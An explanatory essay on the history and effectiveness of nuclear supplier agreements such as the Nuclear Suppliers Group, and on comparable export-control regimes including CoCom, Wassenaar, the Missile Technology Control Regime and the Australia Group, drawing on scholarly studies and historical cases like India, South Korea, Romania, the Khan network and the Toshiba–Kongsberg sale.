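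The Soviet Union limited how strict the Americans could be. It answered Atoms for Peace by offering unaligned countries nuclear aid with fewer safeguards. After China used Soviet help to develop nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union became more cautious for about a decade.

### Did dependence discourage weapons programmes?

Many experts feared that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons, because reactors give a country trained engineers and a source of plutonium. Miller used yearly data on countries from 1954 to 2000 to test whether those with power reactors were more likely to begin pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. He counted a country as pursuing them if it took an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision to build a bomb or developing technology with no other use. He also compared how weapons programmes turned out and how the United States responded to them. Except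 in the first row, the table counts reactors under construction as well as those in operation.

| | With power reactors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting to pursue weapons (operating reactors only) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Annual chance of starting to pursue weapons | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
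| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, and neither difference is statistically significant. The percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes, and only one of those was in a country with an operating reactor, so how a single country is classified can matter a great deal. Iran, for example, counts as having an energy programme, although work on its reactor had stopped by the time it began pursuing weapons.

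Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for wealth and industry or for political factors such as rivalries and alliances. In seven of them, countries with nuclear energy were less likely to pursue weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. In one of the other two, the odds of pursuing weapons were 40 per cent higher in countries with nuclear energy and about seven times as high in countries with an industrial base.

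These models do not measure dependence on foreign fuel, so they cannot show that such dependence held any country back. They do suggest that nuclear energy did not greatly increase the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to experts' fears. Miller's explanation is that energy programmes make weapons easier to build but also create political obstacles, including closer scrutiny. American intelligence agencies were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme in a country with reactors, although they were also more likely to overestimate it.

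The other obstacle is the harm that losing supplies would do. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. His evidence that this mattered comes from individual countries. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy in the 1970s and had secretly begun work on a bomb. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over its nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to provide half of the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar American threat, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea dropped a planned reprocessing plant. Both Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

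Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defence, and American officials threatened to withdraw that protection too, so the effect of American control over fuel is hard to isolate. Miller accepts that these are easy cases for his argument. All the countries he examines as successes, including Sweden and Japan, were allies or friends of the United States.

Four countries built bombs despite having energy programmes. France chose reactors that could make weapons plutonium without foreign supplies, and it faced no American sanctions. India and Pakistan did face sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when other foreign policy goals took priority. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because foreign governments also objected to apartheid. The threat of losing supplies therefore gave them little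 reason to comply.

A government determined to build a bomb could also do without nuclear power, in which case control over reactor fuel gave suppliers no hold over it. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, and North Korea also built its plutonium reactor in secret.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, however, found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons. His data include agreements on research reactors, and more than twenty of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. His finding is therefore compatible with Miller's, since sharing nuclear knowledge may make weapons more likely while long-term dependence on imported fuel may make them less likely.

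### How the United States lost its position

By 1974 customers had booked all the capacity of the American enrichment plants. The United States stopped taking new foreign orders, and Congress blocked President Ford's attempts to expand production. Countries planning reactors had to find another supplier of fuel.

Europeans were already preparing to supply enriched uranium themselves. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together, through a company called Urenco. France had launched a rival, Eurodif, with several European partners in 1973. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. The Soviet Union was also selling enriched uranium to Western Europe.

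India's nuclear test in May 1974 led Congress to tighten American export rules and the main suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a buyer without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself or bought elsewhere. It also needed American consent to reprocess used American fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities until 1992, so for 14 years a buyer could often avoid that condition by choosing another seller.

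The Act also affected existing customers. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years, and India had accepted inspections there. The new law required inspections at India's other facilities, which India refused. President Carter wanted to keep India from turning to the Soviet Union, and in September 1980 the Senate allowed him to send another fuel shipment by 48 votes to 46. The Reagan administration later arranged for France to supply Tarapur instead. India kept its fuel supply without opening its other facilities to inspectors, and the United States gained a reputation for changing its terms after signing a contract.

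The American share of the market fell quickly. The United States had once been the only supplier of enriched uranium to the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, but by 1977 the Soviet Union provided more than half. American companies' share of reactor exports outside the communist countries fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to 39 per cent in 1978–80. Between 1990 and 2020 the United States exported 6 power reactors, while Russia exported 16. The last American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013, and the United States came to rely partly on Russian enrichment.

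### Would Europe have built its plants anyway?

The dates suggest that Europe would have built its own enrichment plants even without the American restrictions. The agreement behind Urenco came four years before the United States stopped taking orders and eight years before the 1978 Act. Eurodif also came before both, and France had already built an enrichment plant for its weapons programme. European governments wanted fuel that did not depend on Washington, and American terms would have had to be extremely attractive to change their minds.

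The 1974 halt probably had more effect on how fast customers left. In 1977 Urenco's plants were still small and Eurodif had not yet begun production, which partly explains why the Soviet Union gained so much of the European market first. With spare capacity, the United States might have kept many of these buyers for another decade or so. Countries that already had American contracts were slower to leave, and three years after the halt Taiwan still felt unable to refuse American demands.

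The 1978 Act is harder to blame, because much of the decline came before it. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, could not determine the overall effect of the tighter export policies, but it found that they were a significant reason American companies had lost reactor contracts in Brazil and Iran. The Act cannot explain the loss in Brazil, because West Germany made its deal there in 1975. West Germany had also been willing to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States opposed.

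Problems at home hurt American reactor exports too. Miller and Volpe attribute much of the decline to public opposition, stricter safety rules and rising construction costs. The number of new reactors planned in the United States fell from 125 in 1974 to 64 in 1977 and 2 in 1984, which left manufacturers with far less business to support their sales abroad.

Trust in American supply was already weak, and the Act damaged it further. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had warned the Senate that more restrictions would "cast further doubt on the credibility of U.S. supply commitments". By the time Carter left office in January 1981, his chief adviser on non-proliferation had told him that allies no longer considered the United States a reliable supplier.

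## Did the nuclear suppliers' agreements slow the spread of weapons?

By the mid-1970s the United States was losing its dominance in supplying enriched uranium, and other countries were offering to sell the plants that make bomb material. It could no longer set the terms of nuclear trade alone and needed the other sellers to adopt similar terms. They did so through two informal bodies, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Three countries have built nuclear weapons since then, compared with seven in the thirty years before. The suppliers' agreements probably contributed somewhat to this slowdown, mostly by delaying weapons programmes and helping to expose them, but many governments that could have built a bomb also chose not to.

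### Lists, conditions and consensus

Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. The treaty does not list the equipment. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier states held meetings in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the rule covered. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they also wanted fair commercial competition, so every seller had to set the same conditions.

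The committee agreed on three conditions for exports to countries without nuclear weapons. The buyer must not use the goods to make nuclear explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on them, and must not pass them to another country without nuclear weapons that refuses safeguards. The committee's list of goods became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

France, a major exporter, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and would not work through a body tied to it. India had not joined either, and its 1974 nuclear test relied on imported technology. After the test, the United States invited France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to separate talks, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

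The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments and two sets of guidelines. Part 1 covers goods made for nuclear use. The buyer's government must promise to use them peacefully, protect them from theft, and ask the seller's consent before passing them on. If it has no nuclear weapons, it must normally also accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Sellers agree to take particular care when selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

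Part 2 covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The group added it in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons programme that had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to build controlled ones. In 2004 the group agreed that governments should also require a licence for unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a nuclear explosive.

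The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines are not legally binding and set no penalty for a government that ignores them. The group has no secretariat and no general budget, and it changes its rules only by consensus. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and decides on its own export licences. To keep sellers from undercutting one another, a government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the other members, which are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale.

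### A theory of the nuclear market

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that buyers of nuclear technology can bargain for better terms when they have several possible suppliers, and that this can lead to them acquiring nuclear weapons.

Suppliers compete for the same contracts, so each fears that a rival will make a better offer. The buyer can exploit this by starting a bidding war. With ten suppliers, a buyer who wants four bidders can choose from 210 possible groups. Even a supplier that is the only one negotiating with the buyer knows that the buyer could go elsewhere.

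Sellers compete on price, quality and conditions, and competition on any of these can help a weapons programme. Cheaper equipment leaves the buyer more money to spend on weapons. A larger reactor produces more used fuel, which contains plutonium. Looser inspections make it easier to divert material, and a seller known for strict inspections may lose the contract.

The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", want to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Their best tool is a supplier cartel that stops its members selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them and puts safeguards on whatever they do sell. Reactor sales can continue, because a country with only a reactor cannot produce material for a bomb. Sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally are poor substitutes, since a country with a willing supplier can replace what it has lost.

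Whether the great powers can form a cartel depends on how many there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single great power can pressure every supplier. Two must cooperate, but each can supervise the suppliers in its own camp. Three or more find it harder to agree on rules and punishments, and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Intense rivalry also makes cooperation harder, because each power gains by undermining the others. The table compares Gheorghe's five predictions with the historical record.

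| Great powers | Predicted control over suppliers | Predicted spread of weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, intense rivalry | Very weak | Sharp rise | No case in the period studied |
| Two, intense rivalry | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74: seven countries built the bomb |
| Several, mild rivalry | Limited | Moderate rise | No case in the period studied |
| Two, mild rivalry | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90: two countries built it |
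| One | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014: one built it and one gave it up |

Gheorghe traced the market behind these numbers by identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She drew on sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. The number of suppliers grew steadily until 1974, and they faced few restrictions on what they sold. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants then fell steeply. Since 1991, the few remaining sales have gone to countries that already had such technology.

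The number of countries trying to get a bomb, or the means to build one quickly, also fell. Twelve were trying or already had the means between 1975 and 1980. By 2014 Gheorghe counted only Saudi Arabia.

The pattern fits the theory, but with only ten countries, the result depends heavily on a few judgements. The first seven include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries that the nuclear market helped. They also include India because of its 1974 test, but India described the test as a peaceful explosion, and some scholars do not count India as nuclear-armed from that date. Excluding the United States and Britain and moving India to the 1980s would leave four countries in the first period and three in the second. The second period was only about half as long, so the slowdown would disappear.

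### How three buyers fared

India is Gheorghe's example of a buyer in a competitive market. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led its nuclear programme, would accept help from any country that attached no political conditions. In 1951 France agreed to work with India on a research reactor. Indian officials told the British and Americans just enough about the French talks to worry them, and in 1955 Britain supplied a better reactor design and left India more control over it. That July Bhabha visited Moscow while the Americans were trying to arrange their own reactor sale. Indian officials later told the Americans about the Soviet offers.

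Canada and the United States agreed in 1956 to provide India with a reactor, CIRUS. An American company later helped design India's first reprocessing plant. India refused international safeguards on its imports and instead made looser arrangements with each supplier. It produced its first plutonium in 1964. CIRUS and the American reprocessing technology were essential to India's 1974 nuclear test.

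Timing, as well as competition, contributed to the weak conditions. Stewart (2025) points out in *Finally a functional regime* that CIRUS came without safeguards partly because the countries made the deal before the IAEA existed.

South Korea began looking for sensitive technology later, after President Nixon announced in 1969 that American allies would have to do more for their own defence. The announcement alarmed South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, and his government asked Canada for reactors suited to making plutonium and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years.

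American officials persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada and the United States also threatened to withhold supplies, and South Korea began to back down in January 1976, the month the NSG adopted its guidelines. Some enrichment experiments continued, but by 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had ended the effort.

The suppliers worked together here, and South Korea could not find another seller. But the United States achieved this by bargaining with two governments over one customer, which also depended on American troops. Under the same guidelines, the result might have been different if the buyer had been less dependent or the French government more stubborn.

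Romania, a Soviet ally, could not get a power reactor from Moscow in the 1950s and turned to the West. It used competition between Britain and France to obtain research equipment, then negotiated for power reactors with five other Western countries. When the head of Canada's state reactor company read the proposed offer, he asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada eventually agreed to supply five reactors.

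Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. In 1978 Romania bought shielded chambers for handling used fuel from a French company, which charged less than its American competitor and accepted lighter inspections. Romania then stopped buying Western nuclear technology because it feared that sellers would insist on inspecting all its facilities. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985, but they needed foreign help to build a full reprocessing plant, and no one would provide it. After the 1989 revolution, Romania kept only a civilian programme.

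Gheorghe treats Romania as a success for the cartel. The French sale fits poorly with that view, because France had accepted the NSG guidelines more than two years earlier and was still winning customers with easier terms. The revolution also removed the leader who had wanted the option of building a bomb, just before the United States tightened the NSG's rules.

### Other reasons for the slowdown

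The political scientist Bryan Early (2020) reviewed Gheorghe's article in H-Diplo's *Article Review 136* and thought simpler explanations would fit the same trends. He suggests that non-proliferation rules as a whole grew stronger over time, whatever the balance between the great powers. These include the NPT, regional treaties banning nuclear weapons, and a 2004 Security Council resolution that requires every country to control sensitive exports. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test what buyers could do with the technology that Atoms for Peace had promoted.

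Both explanations leave a role for the suppliers' agreements. Early counts the two groups' rules among those that grew stronger, and sees the NSG as one result of what suppliers learned in 1974. He and Gheorghe disagree about why suppliers became more careful. He expects the next 10 to 20 years to provide a better test, because her theory predicts that sales of sensitive plants will rise sharply as the number of great powers grows.

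A fall in demand for nuclear weapons would be a bigger problem for the claim that the suppliers slowed their spread. Gheorghe deliberately leaves aside why governments want nuclear weapons, yet their reasons changed in the same years. Most countries promised in the NPT not to build them, and many risked losing an American alliance if they did. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, names seven countries whose programmes appear to have stalled largely because the government had no clear reason to continue: Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia, West Germany, Brazil and Argentina.

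Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, gives a different account of Brazil. It presents Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that faced united suppliers, while China, India and Israel had benefited from earlier competition among suppliers. Both accounts of Brazil could be true, since a government with only a mild interest in the bomb may give up once it becomes harder to get. Iraq had a much stronger motive and got around the controls until the 1991 Gulf War.

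Demand for nuclear power fell too. In Gheorghe's figures, total sales of nuclear facilities declined after 1975, even though the NSG allowed reactor exports. Some of that decline would have happened without any cartel, because electricity companies were ordering fewer reactors. However, a shrinking market should also make sellers more desperate, and French companies offered Romania generous terms partly because they needed the business. Even in those conditions, few suppliers sold enrichment or reprocessing plants, which is some evidence that the agreements restrained them.

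The NSG was also much weaker in its early years than Gheorghe's account suggests. Stewart uses British government archives to show that the group left its main problems unsolved in the 1970s. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but France refused. The members agreed on a trigger list and weaker guidelines, and then did not meet between 1978 and 1991.

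Pakistan benefited from this gap. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but without a working forum, suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. Pakistan became one of the two countries to build a bomb while the cartel was, according to Gheorghe, strong.

Gheorghe's main figures count whole facilities, not components. A country that could no longer buy an enrichment plant might buy the parts and assemble one, as Pakistan and Iraq tried to do. The figures therefore show that suppliers stopped selling complete plants, but overstate how much control suppliers had over the technology.

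### An exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its weapons programme to inspectors. In 2008 the United States asked the group to make an exception.

India offered several commitments in return, which *India NSG Exemption* (2008) summarises. It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, align its export controls with the NSG's, and not transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group adopted the exception by consensus on 6 September 2008, after a three-day meeting in Vienna. Suppliers could then sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities.

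Members did not reach the consensus easily. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* also reports reluctance among members, and notes that members must tell the group about any transfers to India they approve.

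Supporters of the exception could point out that India had kept its bomb through decades of restrictions, so continuing to refuse it nuclear goods was unlikely to make it disarm. The exception at least gave India a reason to accept more inspections and control its own exports. But India, whose test had led to the NSG, could now buy nuclear goods without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Other governments could conclude that a country with enough strategic value to the United States might eventually get the same treatment.

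The exception also made the group's politics more difficult. The NSG began to consider Indian membership in 2011. The United States and Russia have supported it, while China has opposed it and favoured Pakistan. China has also supplied Pakistan with nuclear technology, although Pakistan has not joined the NPT. Gheorghe sees these disputes as early signs that rivalry among three great powers is weakening the cartel.

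In Gheorghe's theory, a single member can stop a sale by objecting. In practice, the NSG does not decide collectively on licences. Its consensus rule allows China alone to keep India out of the group, but does not allow the other members to stop a Chinese export to Pakistan.

Many countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) object to the controls themselves. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes a long dispute over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to sharing the technology. Developing countries argue that export controls violate the article. The United States replies that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. China belongs to the NSG but proposed three UN resolutions on the subject, which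 the General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support.

### Could countries manage without the suppliers?

Even a united cartel can deny only what a buyer needs to import. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks that enriching uranium no longer requires imports. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

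Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

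If Kemp is right, nuclear weapons spread more slowly in the years when they became easier to make, which seriously challenges the idea that control over supply explains the slowdown. Kemp's explanation is political. He argues that most governments value their trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and that many regard giving up such weapons as part of being a responsible state. He therefore wants governments to spend less effort on controlling technology and more on reducing the security threats and the prestige that make a bomb attractive.

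Kemp's evidence has limits, however. The countries that set out to build centrifuges were probably better prepared than those that did not try, so their success is weaker evidence that the others could have done the same. Kemp accepts that a government must be able to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq could not. Building a working centrifuge is also only one part of a weapons programme. Several governments determined to enrich uranium chose to buy the technology rather than develop it themselves.

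### The Khan network and the evidence on delay

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from Urenco, the European enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistani officials have said the network acted without the government, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this.

The network exploited uneven enforcement among countries. Blackford (2005) examined Malaysia and South Africa, which both failed to apply adequate nuclear export controls. Malaysia was outside the NSG, but South Africa had belonged to it since 1995. Blackford also lists weaknesses in the wider system, including poor enforcement, countries that do not take part, and too little sharing of the information needed to find secret programmes.

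Montgomery argues that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual view that they sped it up. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They also didn't include the practical knowledge of its designers. Pakistan changed its own plans to use the stolen ones, and by Kemp's estimate it needed six years to reach a working design. Countries that developed simpler machines by themselves took two years on average.

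Khan's customers had similar trouble. Iran recognised that it had bought a poor design but could not test a machine with a new design until 2009. Libya never built a working enrichment programme. North Korea did better and was probably making its own parts by 2009. But its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium, which weakens Gheorghe's claim that Pakistani enrichment technology enabled North Korea to become a nuclear-armed state.

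The sales also exposed the buyers, because they all needed the same distinctive parts. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed centrifuge parts from the factory and had the ship carrying them, the *BBC China*, stopped. Exposing the network revealed information about its customers' programmes, which later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges.

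Export controls contributed to this outcome by making open purchases difficult. A government that could otherwise have bought a complete, working plant from an experienced company had to deal with middlemen who supplied used and sometimes broken parts. This caused delays that gave other governments time to discover the programmes and respond. Libya gave up its nuclear effort, and Iran's was still small enough for negotiations to limit it.

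Montgomery may go too far in calling the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation. Pakistan's six years look slow compared with programmes in countries with stronger industries, but Pakistan might have taken longer without the stolen plans. Iran's purchases gave it a start on an enrichment programme that governments were still trying to restrain many years later. The evidence that controls slowed these programmes and made them easier to find is stronger than the evidence that Khan's customers would have done better without his help.

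The benefit also depends on buyers continuing to order from abroad. A government that built its own basic centrifuges from ordinary materials would avoid faulty parts and the intelligence agencies that watch for orders. Kemp adds that centrifuge plants are very hard to detect. Export controls offer little protection against such a programme, since there may be no sale or shipment to stop or trace.

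### What the two sides agree on

Gheorghe and Kemp both accept that refusing a sale cannot stop a country that has another source. Gheorghe thinks the source is usually a seller outside the cartel, as Pakistan was for Iran and North Korea, while Kemp points to the country's own engineers. Both also think controls can hold some countries back. Gheorghe's examples include South Korea and Romania, which could not replace the reprocessing technology that foreign suppliers refused to sell them. Kemp says technical barriers can hinder governments that are bad at running large research projects.

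They also agree that suppliers cannot ignore why a government wants a bomb. Gheorghe argues that limits on Saudi Arabia's access to enrichment technology must be combined with efforts to address its fear of a nuclear-armed Iran. This is close to Kemp's advice, although Gheorghe would still make a strong cartel the main defence.

Gheorghe and Kemp disagree mainly about how many countries still need foreign suppliers. Gheorghe thinks most countries seeking a bomb depend on the market for at least part of what they need, while Kemp expects technical controls to matter only for a small number of badly organised states.

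## What do controls on other goods show?

It is hard to tell from nuclear technology alone how much a supplier cartel can achieve, because the number of sellers, the difficulty of the technology and the demand for weapons all changed over the same decades. Governments have also restricted trade in computers, missile parts, chemicals and refrigerants, which differ widely in how many firms sold them and how easily buyers could replace them.

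### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In November 1949 the United States and its allies agreed to coordinate an embargo on exports of strategic technology to communist countries. They ran it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. CoCom began with seven members and ended with 17, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods such as computers, machine tools and jet engines.

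CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, attributes its early cohesion to American aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods east. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the European members were pressing for looser controls. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958.

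A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed good had to ask the others for an exception, and a single objection was enough to block it. The United States used this veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* In 1977 CoCom turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The United States had also made 419 of the requests, because American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many advanced computers. Companies may not have requested exceptions they expected to be refused, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the controls were weak.

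Governments could also get around the veto. A member could declare that its national interest required a sale, which happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government did not submit a difficult case to CoCom. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) recounts that the US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could get such presses from France, where companies had exported them without asking CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

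Disputes like this made CoCom members suspect each other's motives. In 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French company eventually won the contract. Carter reversed the decision the following year. French officials complained that a member might veto a rival's export until its own companies could make the same product. The Office of Technology Assessment had no proof that commercial motives decided such cases, but the suspicion made cooperation harder.

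CoCom worked best for goods that few countries could make, but several could make steel pipe. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the wide pipe needed for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. The United States went through NATO because it knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom. Under American pressure, West German companies cancelled existing contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year.

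Officials in Europe and Japan generally told the Office of Technology Assessment that abolishing CoCom would make only a small difference. They said they would still refuse to sell weapons and that the Soviet Union had little to offer in payment for more Western technology. However, their countries stood to gain from looser controls. Others argued that the Soviet Union would have been a stronger military opponent without CoCom.

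### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy, according to the US National Academies. CoCom's best-known failure began soon after.

Moscow learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet buyers then looked for Western machines that could make quieter ones. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to supply four large milling machines, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, agreed to provide the computers that guided them.

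Wrubel describes how the companies got export licences by lying. They declared that the machines could move along only two axes, which CoCom allowed, when the machines had nine. They also claimed the machines were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese inspectors did not question the application, or notice that Toshiba had shipped a different machine from the one on the permit. Engineers from Japan and Norway then travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the equipment.

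Western intelligence agencies apparently discovered nothing about the deal until 1985. Japanese officials said the Moscow manager of a small trading firm involved in the deal had threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had worked out what happened from a series of clues.

A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to regain its advantage. Each machine had a catalogue price of only $4–5 million. The cost to the United States is uncertain, because Japan disputed the damage and Soviet engineers had also made submarines quieter by other means.

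The veto did not prevent this sale because nobody asked CoCom for an exception. Stopping it depended on whether two small national licensing offices could tell that a company was lying. Six officials oversaw Norway's export licences, compared with 488 in the American licensing office. Afterwards, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for such violations from three years to five, and promised to double its licensing staff.

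A country may gain little from having only a few foreign companies to watch if their governments do not check those companies' shipments. Each government that joins a supplier cartel adds another licensing office that a buyer can try to deceive.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Arrangement's own history lists 33 founding members, including Russia and several other countries that CoCom had been set up to embargo.

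Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus, as CoCom did, but it gives a member that wants looser controls much more power. Any CoCom member could block another member's sale, whereas Wassenaar lets each government decide on its own exports and allows a single objection to keep a new product off the shared control list.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the list, and a growing number of governments have responded by adopting the controls separately, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. The European Union added its own entries in 2025, including some for quantum computers and very powerful chips. In November 2026 it extended its controls to more data-centre chips and chip-making equipment, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The United States, Japan and the Netherlands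 had already coordinated their controls on chip-making machines outside Wassenaar.

Acting separately gets around the Russian veto, but it leaves a serious gap for goods that Russian or Chinese companies also make.

### Missiles, chemicals and biological equipment

Many of the goods that two other groups control have more suppliers and more ordinary uses. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and has 35 members, aims to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Australia Group, which began in 1985 and has 43 participants, covers materials and equipment that could help make chemical and biological weapons. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both work by consensus and have no legally binding rules. SIPRI notes that a growing number of countries outside the groups also apply their controls.

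The missile regime's strictest controls apply to complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Few countries sell these, but one willing seller can be enough to undermine the controls. North Korea never joined the regime and sold ballistic missiles to several countries, including Iran and Syria.

Small drones have far more suppliers. In August 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on them, partly because buyers could get similar products worldwide. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026) explains that most commercial drones had needed a licence for many destinations, because the controls applied to models that could fly for as little as 30 minutes. The new threshold is three hours. The government kept the missile regime's limits for long-range drones. It also kept strict controls on drones with certain thermal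 cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, so that an adversary could not buy a cheap drone and remove the valuable parts.

Controlling key parts is a sensible way to control a product that many companies make, because a particular sensor inside it may still come from only a few suppliers. This works only as long as those parts remain hard to replace.

Chemicals and biological equipment offer fewer such opportunities. Governments created the Australia Group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had obtained many of the materials through ordinary trade. Factories around the world use the same kinds of chemicals to make pesticides, plastics and medicines, and vaccine producers need some of the same equipment as a biological weapons programme, so refusing all sales would harm many legitimate customers. Members instead require licences and examine who is buying and why. They also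 tell one another when they refuse a licence, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, depends much less on controlling suppliers. It forbids every member to make or keep chemical weapons, whether it buys its chemicals abroad or produces them at home. Governments must declare certain chemical plants, and international inspectors can visit them. The restrictions on trade with non-members support the treaty but now affect very few countries, because nearly every country has joined.

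Syria shows the limits of both approaches. It had built a chemical arsenal despite the Australia Group. It joined the Convention in 2013 only after a mass poisoning near Damascus and an American threat of military strikes, and international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again.

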